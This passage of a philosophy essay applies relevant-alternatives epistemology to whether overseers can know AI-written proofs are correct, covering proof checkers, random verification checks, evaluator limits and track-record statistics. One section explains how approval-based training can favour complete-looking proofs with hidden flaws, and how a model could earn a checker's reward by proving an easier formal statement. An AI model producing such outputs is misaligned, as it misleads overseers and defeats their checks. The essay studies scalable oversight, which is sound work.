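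Vogel did take it up, and held that the visitor knows the animal isn't a disguised mule because she has good evidence. Zoos generally exhibit genuine specimens, a disguise would be a lot of trouble, and she has no reason to suspect one. He added that she relies on the same background information to know the animal is a zebra. Suppose she is driving through ranchland and sees a striped, horse-like animal in a roadside pen. It looks as much like a zebra as the one in the zoo, but Vogel thought it far from clear that she could know it was one, because she has no information that makes an oddly coloured mule less likely.

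### Discriminating and favouring support

Carter and Pritchard agree that the visitor has this evidence, but they think Vogel's kind of answer makes perceptual knowledge too hard to get. A child who can pick out zebras from the other animals in a zoo may know nothing about how zoos work or what fraud would cost. Surely, they suggest, she can know just by looking that the animal is a zebra. (Vogel had considered such a child and wondered whether she knew only that the animal looked like a zebra.)

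Carter and Pritchard's own solution depends on the distinction between discriminating and favouring support, which Pritchard introduced in *Relevant Alternatives, Perceptual Knowledge and Discrimination* (2010). Someone has discriminating support when she can tell the true case from an alternative, as an expert zoologist can if she sees at a glance that an animal is a zebra and not a disguised mule. Favouring support makes the true case more credible than an alternative without enabling her to tell them apart by inspection. An ordinary visitor to the zoo has this kind of support because she knows that the deception would be expensive, easy to discover and pointless, and that the zoo's owner would be penalised for it. According to Carter and Pritchard, the zoologist and the visitor can both know that the animal isn't a disguised mule, but they know it in different ways.

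One can put the distinction roughly in terms of probability, although Carter and Pritchard do not. Let A stand for how the animal appears to the person looking at it:

P(zebra | A) / P(mule | A) = [P(A | zebra) / P(A | mule)] × [P(zebra) / P(mule)].

For the zoologist, the first factor on the right is large, because a disguised mule would almost never look to her the way this animal does. For the visitor it is exactly 1, so her confidence depends entirely on the second factor, which her background evidence makes very large. The two could be equally confident. But if the zoo began disguising its mules, the visitor would have to lower her confidence, while the zoologist could still trust her eyes.

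Experts can also provide favouring support. Suppose a zebra looks unhealthy because it has eaten red maple leaves. The visitor can't tell by looking whether it is a sick zebra or a mule with severe dermatitis, but experts have told her that some of the zebras are ill from eating the leaves. Carter and Pritchard say that she may then dismiss the possibility that it is a mule, even though she still can't tell the two apart by sight. The experts' information is enough here because it explains the animal's appearance and nothing suggests that there are mules in the pen. If half the animals in the pen were sick mules, hearing that some of the zebras were ill would not help her much.

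### When each kind of support is enough

Carter and Pritchard then distinguish two ways an alternative can be relevant. It has primary relevance if it might plausibly occur in the person's environment, like an elephant in a zoo. To have perceptual knowledge, she must be able to discriminate the real case from such alternatives. An alternative has secondary relevance if it would not plausibly occur but has become relevant in another way, most simply because she has thought of it and seen that it conflicts with what she believes. Favouring support is enough to exclude an alternative that has only secondary relevance.

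This explains why the child can know that the animal is a zebra as long as nobody mentions disguised mules. If somebody does, the child won't be able to say why she may dismiss the idea, and Carter and Pritchard think she then loses her knowledge. The adult visitor can keep hers by drawing on what she knows about zoos. She can also come to know by deduction that the animal is not a disguised mule, so closure holds.

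An alternative can undermine a person's knowledge even if she never thinks of it. Suppose the zoo has put up signs falsely saying that the animals are disguised mules, and an inattentive visitor misses them. Carter and Pritchard hold that she lacks knowledge because she should have noticed the possibility but didn't, and so has no view about why she may dismiss it. Specific grounds for doubt also need a specific answer. If a zoo employee tells her that the animal is a mule, replying that such tricks are expensive may not be enough.

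Carter and Pritchard conclude that to exclude an alternative of secondary relevance, a person must understand why her evidence counts against it. They adapt an example from Jonathan Schaffer, in which a professor shows a student a goldfinch and asks whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. The student sees its black wings, which canaries don't have, but doesn't realize that they settle the question. He has evidence that favours a goldfinch but doesn't know that the bird is one. Similarly, a visitor who had memorized the sentence "disguises are expensive" without seeing how it applied to the animal in front of her would not meet this requirement.

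If disguised mules might plausibly be present, however, they have primary relevance, and the visitor can know by sight that she is looking at a zebra only if she can tell the two apart by sight. No amount of favouring support makes up for lacking that ability. Suppose a zoo keeps 97 zebras and three disguised mules, each in its own pen. A visitor who knows these numbers has strong evidence that the animal in front of her is a zebra, but on Carter and Pritchard's account she lacks perceptual knowledge that it is, just as Henry lacks perceptual knowledge among the façades.

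She might still know it in some other way. If the zoo's vet had tested this animal and told her it was a zebra, most people would say she knew, although she still couldn't see the difference. Carter and Pritchard's requirement applies to perceptual knowledge, but this would be knowledge by testimony.

### Whether favouring support is strong enough

Echeverri accepts closure but doubts that the visitor's background evidence is good enough for knowledge. Evidence can favor one claim over its rival without being good enough to know that the rival is false. A detective, for example, may have better evidence against the butler than against the cook without knowing that the cook is innocent.

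The same gap appears in the "favouring principle", which Pritchard offered in place of a requirement to discriminate. As Cockram (2016) words it in *Pritchard, Revisionism and Warranted Assertability*, if a person knows one thing, knows a second, and knows that the first entails the second, then she has better evidence for the first than for the denial of the second. The principle describes someone who already knows both things, so it doesn't follow that anyone whose evidence favours the zebra over the mule knows that the animal isn't a mule.

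Echeverri argues that the visitor's evidence falls short on either view of evidence. Infallibilists hold that knowledge requires evidence that guarantees the belief is true. The cost of disguising a mule doesn't guarantee that, and under Carter and Pritchard's own rules the visitor may not rely on what she sees once someone has given her a reason to doubt it. Fallibilists allow knowledge on weaker evidence. Echeverri argues against them from the principle that a person who still knows something after recognizing a possible error must be able to say, without obvious incoherence, that she knows it.

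To show how demanding this is, Echeverri imagines that the visitor hears a rumour from John that the zoo has replaced its zebra with a painted mule to save money. She knows that John often lies, which is a reason to set the rumour aside. But liars sometimes tell the truth, and he thinks she cannot coherently claim to know that the animal is a zebra while admitting that John may be right this time. She can still say that she knows it is very likely a zebra. He concludes that she loses her original knowledge while making the deduction. The closure principle applies only to someone who keeps that knowledge, so the case does not refute it.

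A referee objected that this quietly brings back infallibilism. Echeverri replies that his principle restricts only people who have become aware of a possible error, and that others can know on fallible evidence. But then a thoughtful person can know less than a careless one with the same evidence, which is awkward. A fallibilist could also say that "I know, but I might be wrong" sounds bad because claiming to know something suggests that the matter is closed. If so, sounding bad doesn't show that the claim is false. Still, Echeverri is right that Carter and Pritchard owe some account of how strong favouring support has to be. He allows that it is sometimes strong enough, as it might be when a scrupulously honest brother who has worked at the zoo for 15 years has said several times that it would never play such a trick.

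Many people feel that the visitor doesn't know the animal isn't a disguised mule. Pritchard explains this feeling by saying that she does know, but that it would be inappropriate for her to say so, because people would take her to mean that she could tell the difference by looking. Cockram's own objection is that this explanation is ad hoc and would also make many everyday remarks inappropriate, such as one about whether a truck is a Ford or a Dodge. If he is right, the feeling that the visitor doesn't know is still some evidence that she doesn't.

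Favouring support must also come from evidence that the suspected error wouldn't cast doubt on. The visitor can use what she knows about zoos because a disguised mule would give her no reason to doubt it. If she suspected that her whole life was a dream, her memories about zoos would be in as much doubt as the animal. Carter and Pritchard treat such radical doubts as a separate problem. A milder version of the problem arises if the zoo's owner is her only source of information about how honest zoos are.

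### The argument against the overseer

These ideas can be combined into an argument that the overseer does not know that an output is correct:

1. A person knows that something is the case only if she can discriminate its being the case from every relevant alternative.
2. A subtle error is a relevant alternative, because the system does sometimes produce outputs with subtle errors.
3. The overseer cannot discriminate correct outputs from outputs with subtle errors.
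4. Therefore, she does not know that a given output is correct.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. None of these philosophers disputes premise 3, but whether it is true depends on who the overseer is. It is true of the journal editor by assumption, while trained reviewers often do better than chance. Doing better than chance doesn't fully answer the argument, though, because Goldman's test is whether a particular look-alike would have fooled the person, and even a specialist would be fooled by the wrong proofs she misses.

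The editor differs most from the zoo visitor on premise 2. Flawed proofs are part of the editor's environment, as façades are part of Henry's. Dretske would very probably count flawed proofs as relevant alternatives, and so would Carter and Pritchard. Goldman was officially neutral about which alternatives are relevant, but the patterns he described suggest that most speakers would count flawed proofs too.

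Stine would ask whether there is some reason to think that this proof is flawed. Another of Vogel's examples suggests that a 3% failure rate is such a reason, though this might be doubted. You parked your car on Avenue A a few hours ago and remember exactly where, so it seems that you know where it is. But thieves take hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and many people feel that you don't know that yours isn't one of them, although it very probably isn't. Vogel compares this with a lottery, in which a win for a particular ticket would not be abnormal and the statistics give some small reason to think that it will win. Likewise, an error in one of the editor's proofs would not be abnormal, and the failure rate gives some small reason to think that there is one. Stine could more easily reject premise 2 for a system with no known failures and no particular reason to expect any.

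Rejecting closure doesn't help the editor either. Dretske could separate knowing that the animal is a zebra from knowing that it isn't a disguised mule. But a correct proof is simply one whose argument contains no error that invalidates it, so the editor can hardly know that a proof is correct without knowing that it contains no such error.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 1. Goldman would accept it, since it is close to his own proposal. Dretske would accept a similar premise that requires conclusive reasons instead of discrimination. Stine requires a person to rule out relevant alternatives, but she doesn't say they must do so by discrimination. She writes that Henry could know he was looking at a barn, even among the façades, if he had evidence that it was not a façade. Vogel would also let a person rule out alternatives with evidence, though his car example shows that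 a high probability may not be enough. Echeverri can reach a similar conclusion without premise 1, since an editor who says "I know this proof is correct, but it may be one of the 3%" sounds as incoherent as the visitor who admits that John may be right.

Carter and Pritchard reject premise 1 as a general claim, because favouring support can exclude alternatives of secondary relevance. But errors that actually occur have primary relevance, and Carter and Pritchard still require discrimination to exclude those, at least for perceptual knowledge. They suggest that a similar account may hold for hearing, and leave open how far it extends beyond perception. If judging a proof is not like recognizing a zebra, their account does not support premise 1 of the argument.

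## How does judging an AI output differ from recognising something by sight?

The zoo visitor believes the animal is a zebra because of how it looks, while the editor believes the proof is correct because it came from a system with a good record. The argument against the overseer takes its main premise from cases like the visitor's, so every difference between the two cases weakens or strengthens it.

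### Looks and sources

Carter and Pritchard require the ability to tell things apart only for knowledge gained by sight. An overseer who relies on where an output came from isn't trying to know by sight, so this requirement doesn't directly apply to her.

The editor may still need to be able to tell her source apart from less reliable ones. Suppose the developer also runs a cheaper model, whose long proofs look just as good but are correct only 60% of the time, and sends it half of all requests without telling customers. Then 78.5% of the proofs that reach her are correct, rather than the 97% she would get from the better model alone. Her proof came from the better model, but it could easily have come from the cheaper one without her noticing, so she is in much the same position as Henry among the barn façades.

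It is easier for the editor to find out which of the two models produced a proof than to judge whether the proof is correct. She can't learn to spot subtle errors in an afternoon, but she can ask for a signed record of which model produced each proof. Even with that record, she still can't tell correct proofs from flawed ones by the same model.

Readers of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have had to ask about the source in this way. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt concerns how the proofs were produced, which is separate from whether they are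 valid. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most but not all of the results followed one fixed procedure.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. Their source is therefore the model together with OpenAI's selection, so the model's success rate over all 4,000 problems would not be the success rate for the manuscripts.

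Relying on a source may also give someone a weaker reason for belief than seeing for herself. Carter and Pritchard discuss epistemological disjunctivism, on which a visitor who looks at a real zebra in good conditions has a better reason for her belief than a visitor fooled by a mule, even though the two animals look the same. The first visitor's reason is that she sees that it is a zebra, which she can do only if it is one. Carter and Pritchard set the view aside as too controversial to build on. If it is right, the first visitor's reason guarantees that her belief is true, and a specialist who sees that each step of a proof follows may have the same kind of reason. The editor's reason is that the system sent the proof, but it also sent the 30 flawed ones, so any knowledge she has rests on evidence that doesn't guarantee the proof is correct.

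### Truths that could not have been otherwise

The animal in the pen might have been a mule, but a valid argument could not have been invalid. Any apparent advantage this gives the editor would also belong to someone who accepted proofs by tossing a coin, whenever the coin picked a valid one. Dretske's test for a conclusive reason has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the editor would have experienced if the valid argument had been invalid, and no such situation is possible.

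Under Pritchard's amended safety condition, a person's belief is safe only if her method could not easily have led her to believe something false. Considering how she would express the belief leads to nearly the same test. "This argument is valid" could not have been false, but "the proof on my desk is valid" could have been, because an invalid proof might have been lying there instead.

Whether the editor could easily have gone wrong depends on how the system's failures are distributed. AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a sound proof on one run and a flawed one on the next. Suppose each run has a 3% chance of failing, whatever the theorem. Then a world where she received a flawed proof differs from the actual world only in a random draw. Her belief is therefore unsafe on Williamson's and Sosa's strict versions of the safety condition,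 and probably on Pritchard's more lenient one, since it is hard to think of a closer world.

Now suppose all 30 failures were among 100 proofs that relied on long numerical estimates, and the system is sound on other kinds of proof. Its overall reliability is still 97%, but if the editor's proof contains no such estimates, the system could not easily have sent her a flawed version of it.

Whether this makes her belief safe depends on what counts as her method. She would have accepted a proof full of estimates just as readily, so her method could be described as accepting whatever the system sends, which could easily have led her wrong. It could also be described as accepting this system's proofs when they contain no estimates, which could not easily have led her wrong. Such descriptions need some limit, because "accepting correct proofs" never leads anyone wrong. The editor can make the second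 description true by changing her policy, so that she accepts proofs without estimates and sends the rest to a specialist. To do this, she needs the specialists' past verdicts sorted by type of proof, but she doesn't need to be able to spot an error.

The fact that mathematical truths are necessary neither helps nor hurts the editor by itself. The related fact that a proof can be copied does help her. She can send it to any number of people or machines, and all of them will examine exactly the same argument, while the visitor has to examine the particular animal in the pen.

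### Checking by machine

One such machine is a proof checker. To use it, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a small, fixed set of rules, and the program rejects the proof if any step does not. The program doesn't have to find the proof, so its core can be short enough for experts to examine closely.

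The difference between the two cases that helps the editor most is that she can run a checker without following the mathematics. If the checker works properly, she will accept valid formal proofs and reject invalid ones, so she can discriminate between them. She is like a zoo visitor who can't tell zebras from disguised mules by looking but has brought a reliable genetic test. Premise 3 of the argument against the overseer, that she cannot discriminate, is then false of the editor for any error the checker would catch.

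A checker does not show that the formal statement means what the author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the checker will accept a valid proof that n − 5 = 0 for some natural number n other than 5. In ordinary arithmetic there is no such number, so the theorem isn't the one a reader would take it to be. Someone still has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the original problem. This usually means reading far less than the whole proof, but it takes expertise that the editor lacks.

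It also matters who wrote the formal version. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalized the results. In such a case the model writes the translation, even though the checker is independent of it. If the model had misread a problem, the same misreading could appear in both the manuscript and the formal statement, and a reader who compared only those two would find that they agreed.

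A machine has checked formal versions of 42% of the main results in the October release, or about 156 results if each of the 372 groups of manuscripts has one. For these, a reader mostly needs to know whether the formal statements are the right ones. For the other 216 or so, she is in the editor's original position, and OpenAI acknowledges that these proofs may contain errors.

Mathematicians had established little about the manuscripts by the middle of the month. OpenAI had withdrawn three of them and revised 14. According to Mint, the revisions dealt with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A checker can miss a wrong statement or a missing hypothesis if the formal version proves something other than what the manuscript claims.

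Together, the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, close to the editor's 3%. This is not an estimate of how many of the proofs are wrong, because it includes only manuscripts in which somebody had found a problem within days, and a problem with a citation may not affect the proof.

The most famous claims in the release include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that major results usually take months or years to review. Engadget said that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times said that the group had not endorsed them. An overseer who relies on other people to check a result may also have to find out whether anyone checked it.

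Asking another AI system did not settle the matter either. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the best-known results. The model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This verdict would be informative if the model rarely condemned correct proofs, but one verdict doesn't show how often it does.

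### Checking by random challenge

A verifier can check some claims with less work, without going through the whole argument. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering challenges, some of which the verifier chooses at random. With a good protocol, the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and rarely accepts a false one, whatever the prover does.

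Rusins Freivalds described a simple random check of this kind in 1977. Suppose an AI system claims that C is the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B. The verifier picks a random list t of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C multiplied by t. If C is correct, the two answers always match.

Here is a small example, with the rows of each matrix in brackets. Let A be [1, 2], [3, 4] and let B be [2, 0], [1, 2]. The correct product is [4, 4], [10, 8], but the system claims that it is [4, 4], [10, 9]. There are four possible lists:

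| t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | fail |

The wrong product passes with two of the four lists. Freivalds showed that a wrong product of any size passes a check at most half the time, wherever the errors are. Its chance of passing is therefore at most 1 in 32 (about 3%) for five independent checks and about one in a million for 20. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while each check takes three million.

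These figures give the chance that a wrong product passes. The chance that a product that has passed is wrong also depends on how often the system makes mistakes. At most about 3% of products that pass five checks are wrong if the system errs half the time, and at most about 0.1% if it errs 3% of the time.

The guarantee requires only that the system commit to C before it learns t, and that the verifier choose t at random and do the arithmetic correctly. It doesn't depend on the system's honesty or record. Because the system doesn't know t when it commits to C, it can't prepare for the check the way it could learn what kind of error a particular reader tends to miss.

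People do make arithmetic mistakes, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when the verifier is a fallible person. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that she carries it out correctly. Then a false claim passes with a probability of at most

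1 − c(1 − q).

With q at 50% and c at 99%, this bound is 50.5%. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the product of the bounds for all the checks so far is no higher than her chosen error rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that her chance of ever accepting a false claim is no higher than that rate, even if the system adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

The conditions are demanding because q has to come from the structure of the task, and c has to hold at every point in the review, including when the system presents accurate answers in a confusing way. An average success rate across many people is not enough. She can accept true claims only if the system also answers adequately, and each extra check adds another chance that a slip will make a true claim fail. In an example with 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues aim to accept at most 5% of false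 claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Running Freivalds's check five times meets both targets, while four runs accept too many false claims and six reject too many true ones.

Doing the whole multiplication once misses the first target, because the reviewer has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake. But this comparison depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets. No human reviewers took part, so nobody yet knows whether they can satisfy the conditions.

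Random checks are also much less likely to catch an error that affects only one place. Zhang and colleagues consider an AI-written conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 100 chance of testing that requirement. An organizer who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to bring her chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Going through the whole list once, carefully, would work better.

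The editor's proof is more like the schedule than the matrices. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, a specialist who checks steps at random and never misjudges one needs about 3,000 checks to reach the same 5% chance of missing the error. Computer scientists know how to rewrite a proof so that any error spreads throughout it and a few random checks will probably find it. But somebody has to formalize the proof first, and then an ordinary proof-checking program is usually enough.

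Questioning a system without prescribed checks carries no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI model gave an answer and another questioned it before accepting or rejecting the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, a small Anthropic model accepted without change 67% of a larger model's correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder set, where the questioner accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small model may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered. The editor would have the same difficulty if she questioned the system about its proof.

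### What the system gains by looking right

The visitor can dismiss the possibility of disguised mules partly because a zoo has nothing to gain from disguising them. This gives her favouring support that doesn't depend on her eyesight. The editor can't dismiss the possibility of subtle errors in the same way, because of how developers train AI systems.

Developers commonly train AI systems partly on human approval. People rate or compare outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, they rate both the same, so their ratings don't make correct proofs more common. The ratings may even make flawed proofs more common. Suppose a system can't find a correct proof, and raters would approve 20% of the time if it admitted it was stuck, but 90% of the time if it produced a complete-looking proof with a hidden flaw. Training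 would then favour the flawed proof, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

This difference puts the overseer in a worse position, because approval-based training discourages the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. Experiments are needed to show how far this concentrates hidden errors in practice, but the editor cannot assume that such errors are as improbable as a mule painted to look like a zebra.

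Developers have some incentive to avoid and correct errors because they care about their reputations, much as a zoo's owner would fear a penalty for fraud, but only errors that somebody finds can damage a reputation. OpenAI quickly withdrew the three manuscripts, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company's repository keeps a history of corrections and removals.

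Developers can also reward something other than approval. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model against a weaker AI verifier made its solutions easier for people to check in a limited time. If the reward comes from a proof checker, the system gets no reward for a proof that only looks right. It could still get the reward by proving a formal statement that is easier than the original problem, so the people who compare the formal statement with the original would have to be especially careful.

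### Who evaluates the evaluator?

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a general theory of what an evaluator can establish. It represents an evaluator as a partition of the possible inputs, in which two inputs share a group if the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Any verdict that depends only on what the evaluator perceives must be the same for every input in a group. The editor puts a correct proof and a subtly flawed version of it in the same group, so she must give them the same verdict. A rating is also a verdict, so a rater like her cannot reward the correct proof over the flawed one.

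In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions of 20 kinds, since the answer can be any digit from 0 to 9 and the reasoning can be valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each containing both valid and flawed solutions. A longer marking guide won't help if it still covers only the answer. A second judge who reads only the reasoning can't tell a 3 from an 8, but together the two judges can distinguish all 20 kinds.

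In general, another evaluator helps only if it can tell apart two inputs that the existing evaluators all confuse. Ten people with the editor's training would see no more than she does. A proof checker and a specialist who reads the formal statement make a much better pair, because the checker can tell whether the proof is valid and the specialist can tell whether the statement is the intended theorem.

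Mahran also describes a regress. Certifying that an evaluator draws all the distinctions it should would require a sharper evaluator, and certifying that one would require a still sharper one. The series may be finite, but it never reaches an evaluator already shown to be adequate. He claims that whoever establishes the facts about what is correct has limits, and that nobody has established what those limits are. He doesn't conclude that there are no such facts.

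The regress is a problem for anyone who holds that the editor must be able to justify her trust in the specialists, and then her trust in whatever supports it. It is less serious for a process reliabilist, who thinks the editor can know a proof is correct if her method of forming that belief is reliable, even if no one has certified the method.

It also doesn't follow that an overseer must be more capable than the system she oversees. Someone who could not have found the factors of 3,599 can still multiply 59 by 61 and see that the answer is right. She could already tell 3,599 from other numbers but lacked a way to find its factors. Mahran separates the ability to draw distinctions from the ability to do a task, and his model leaves out how hard an answer is to compute. But oversight often depends on some answers being hard to find and easy to check. A proof checker is not a counterexample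 to his theory, which can count a person and her tools as a single evaluator. But the proof checker does show that the sharper evaluator at the next stage can be a short program instead of a greater intelligence.

The theory fits the editor better than it fits most reviewers. Mahran assumes that an evaluator either can or cannot tell two inputs apart, but trained reviewers catch a given kind of error some of the time. He leaves open how well his results extend to such cases.

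The same regress arises for eyesight. Nobody has checked the visitor's eyes against sharper eyes of unquestioned accuracy, yet most people would say that she knows a zebra when she sees one. If the regress ruled out knowing that AI outputs are correct, it would rule out knowledge by sight too. People trust their eyes partly because touch, other people and later events would have exposed most serious visual mistakes. An overseer can trust a specialist or a checker for the same reason, if their mistakes would also have come to light.

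## What can a track record establish?

A track record is a source's past outputs together with verdicts on whether each was correct. The editor's record of 970 correct proofs and 30 wrong ones is the best evidence she has, but she couldn't have marked the proofs herself. So far we have assumed that the specialists' verdicts are right. Without that assumption, she needs some way to judge a source whose work she can't follow. Laypeople had the same problem with human experts long before AI.

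### How a layperson can score an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form by asking how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other without becoming an expert herself. She might go by the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, or their track records. Goldman thought track records might be her best evidence.

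Goldman argues that a layperson can check some of an expert's past answers because a claim can be out of her reach at one time and within it at another. This addresses the problem that she has to know the right answers to score the expert, and if she already knew them, she would not need the expert. In 2000, only someone with specialized knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. If a person makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, the layperson can conclude that this person has some special knowledge, without learning any astronomy herself.

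The same goes for repairs and cures. A car owner may not know which part to replace, but she can see that the car runs again after the mechanic replaces it. Repeated successes of this kind are unlikely to be luck, because there are so many wrong answers to choose from. Goldman points out that a doctor who prescribes an effective medicine has picked it from tens of thousands.

An AI system that forecasts electricity demand or diagnoses faults in machines can build up a record that anyone can score. The editor's system can't, because nobody can see that a proof is valid just by waiting. She depends on the specialists, so she needs a reason to trust them. Goldman suggests that once a layperson has verified a few experts by their results, she can reasonably extend some trust to the people they have trained or vouched for. The editor's trust in the specialists may rest on a chain like this, which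 is weaker evidence than seeing a predicted eclipse occur.

### Does it take expertise to use a record?

One objection to Goldman is that applying his criteria itself takes expertise. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but is also pessimistic about their attempts to assess the experts instead. The objection is more serious for some criteria than for others.

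The problem is most serious for arguments. Goldman thought that a layperson could sometimes learn from a debate she didn't fully understand, because an expert who answers every point probably knows more than one who answers none. But she has to tell real answers from ones that only sound real. Goldman warned that well-coached witnesses can reply quickly and smoothly without knowing much, and AI systems produce fluent replies to almost anything.

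Interests are easier to assess. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can find out who paid for a report, but it is harder to decide how far to discount it, since companies may also have chosen to study the more promising drugs.

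The objection is weakest for track records with plain outcomes, such as eclipses, which people can notice without training. Even then, the layperson has to know whether the questions were hard, since someone who predicts every evening that the sun will rise has a perfect record. Conversely, Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague. Huang adds that laypeople rarely see an expert's past opinions, since scientists publish only a fraction of what they think.

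These difficulties are smaller for AI systems than for people. A developer can log every output, and a tester can give several systems the same 1,000 questions, which no group of human experts would agree to answer. The overseer then needs some skill in reading records, which is mostly statistics. The editor could learn this much faster than she could learn to judge the proofs.

### How many checks are enough?

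A few correct eclipse predictions show that someone knows astronomy, but not how often she is wrong. An overseer who accepts AI outputs in bulk also needs to know their error rate.

Suppose the specialists check n proofs and find no errors. If the system's error rate is e, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − e)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%:

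(1 − e)^n = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

If n checks find no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) So 300 clean checks support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". If each proof took a week to check, 3,000 checks would take one specialist about 58 years.

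A single error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a system that errs just 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without an error. For the editor's record of 30 errors in 1,000, a similar calculation gives a true error rate between about 2% and 4%.

The bound means that a system with an error rate above 1% would produce 300 clean results less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how common good systems are. If nine in ten comparable systems err 1% of the time and the rest err 0.1% of the time, then 37% of the systems that pass 300 checks without an error have the 1% error rate.

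The rule also assumes that the checked proofs are a random sample of those the editor will rely on. A developer breaks this assumption by submitting only its best proofs, or by testing 20 versions of a system and publishing the cleanest record. If all 20 versions err 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes 300 checks without an error.

Conditions have to stay the same as well. If the developer changes the model or gives it less time for each problem, the old record describes a different source. (Whether a record on one kind of task supports trust on another is a harder question.)

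Finally, the checks have to be independent. Suppose the 300 proofs consist of ten variations on each of 30 problems, and the system always gets all ten variations right or all ten wrong. The specialists have in effect tested it only 30 times, and the bound is 9.5%.

### When the grader misses errors

All of this assumes that the verdicts are correct. Suppose a less able grader, instead of specialists, marks the editor's 1,000 proofs. He never fails a correct proof, but he catches only 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The record then shows 99.4% accuracy instead of 97%, and the true error rate is five times the recorded rate.

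In general, if the grader flags a share d of the wrong outputs and a share f of the correct ones, the recorded error rate is

r = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

If the editor marked the proofs herself and passed every one that looked correct to her, she would pass all 1,000. Her record would measure how convincing the proofs are, which she already knew. A record that depends on the overseer's own inspection therefore leaves out subtle errors.

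Missed errors also weaken the rule of three, because a clean run means less if the grader would have overlooked most errors anyway.

| Clean checks | Upper bound if the grader catches every error | Upper bound if he catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A plausible error total doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right. If 30 proofs were wrong, a grader who caught 6 of them and failed 24 correct ones would report the true number of errors, even though four-fifths of the proofs he failed were correct.

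If the overseer knows how good the grader is, she can correct for his mistakes by solving the formula for e:

e = (r − f) / (d − f).

With r at 0.6%, d at 20% and f at zero, this gives the true rate of 3%. To measure d, she can plant known errors among the outputs and see how many he finds. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the system's own. If he finds 60% of the planted ones, she will take d to be 60% and estimate the error rate at 1%. If d equals f, his verdicts carry no information about the proofs, and the formula divides by zero.

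She could also bring in a second grader, but his agreement may be worth nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Let H be the claim in question, and suppose that X has already endorsed it. Y's endorsement counts as further evidence only if

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H is false).

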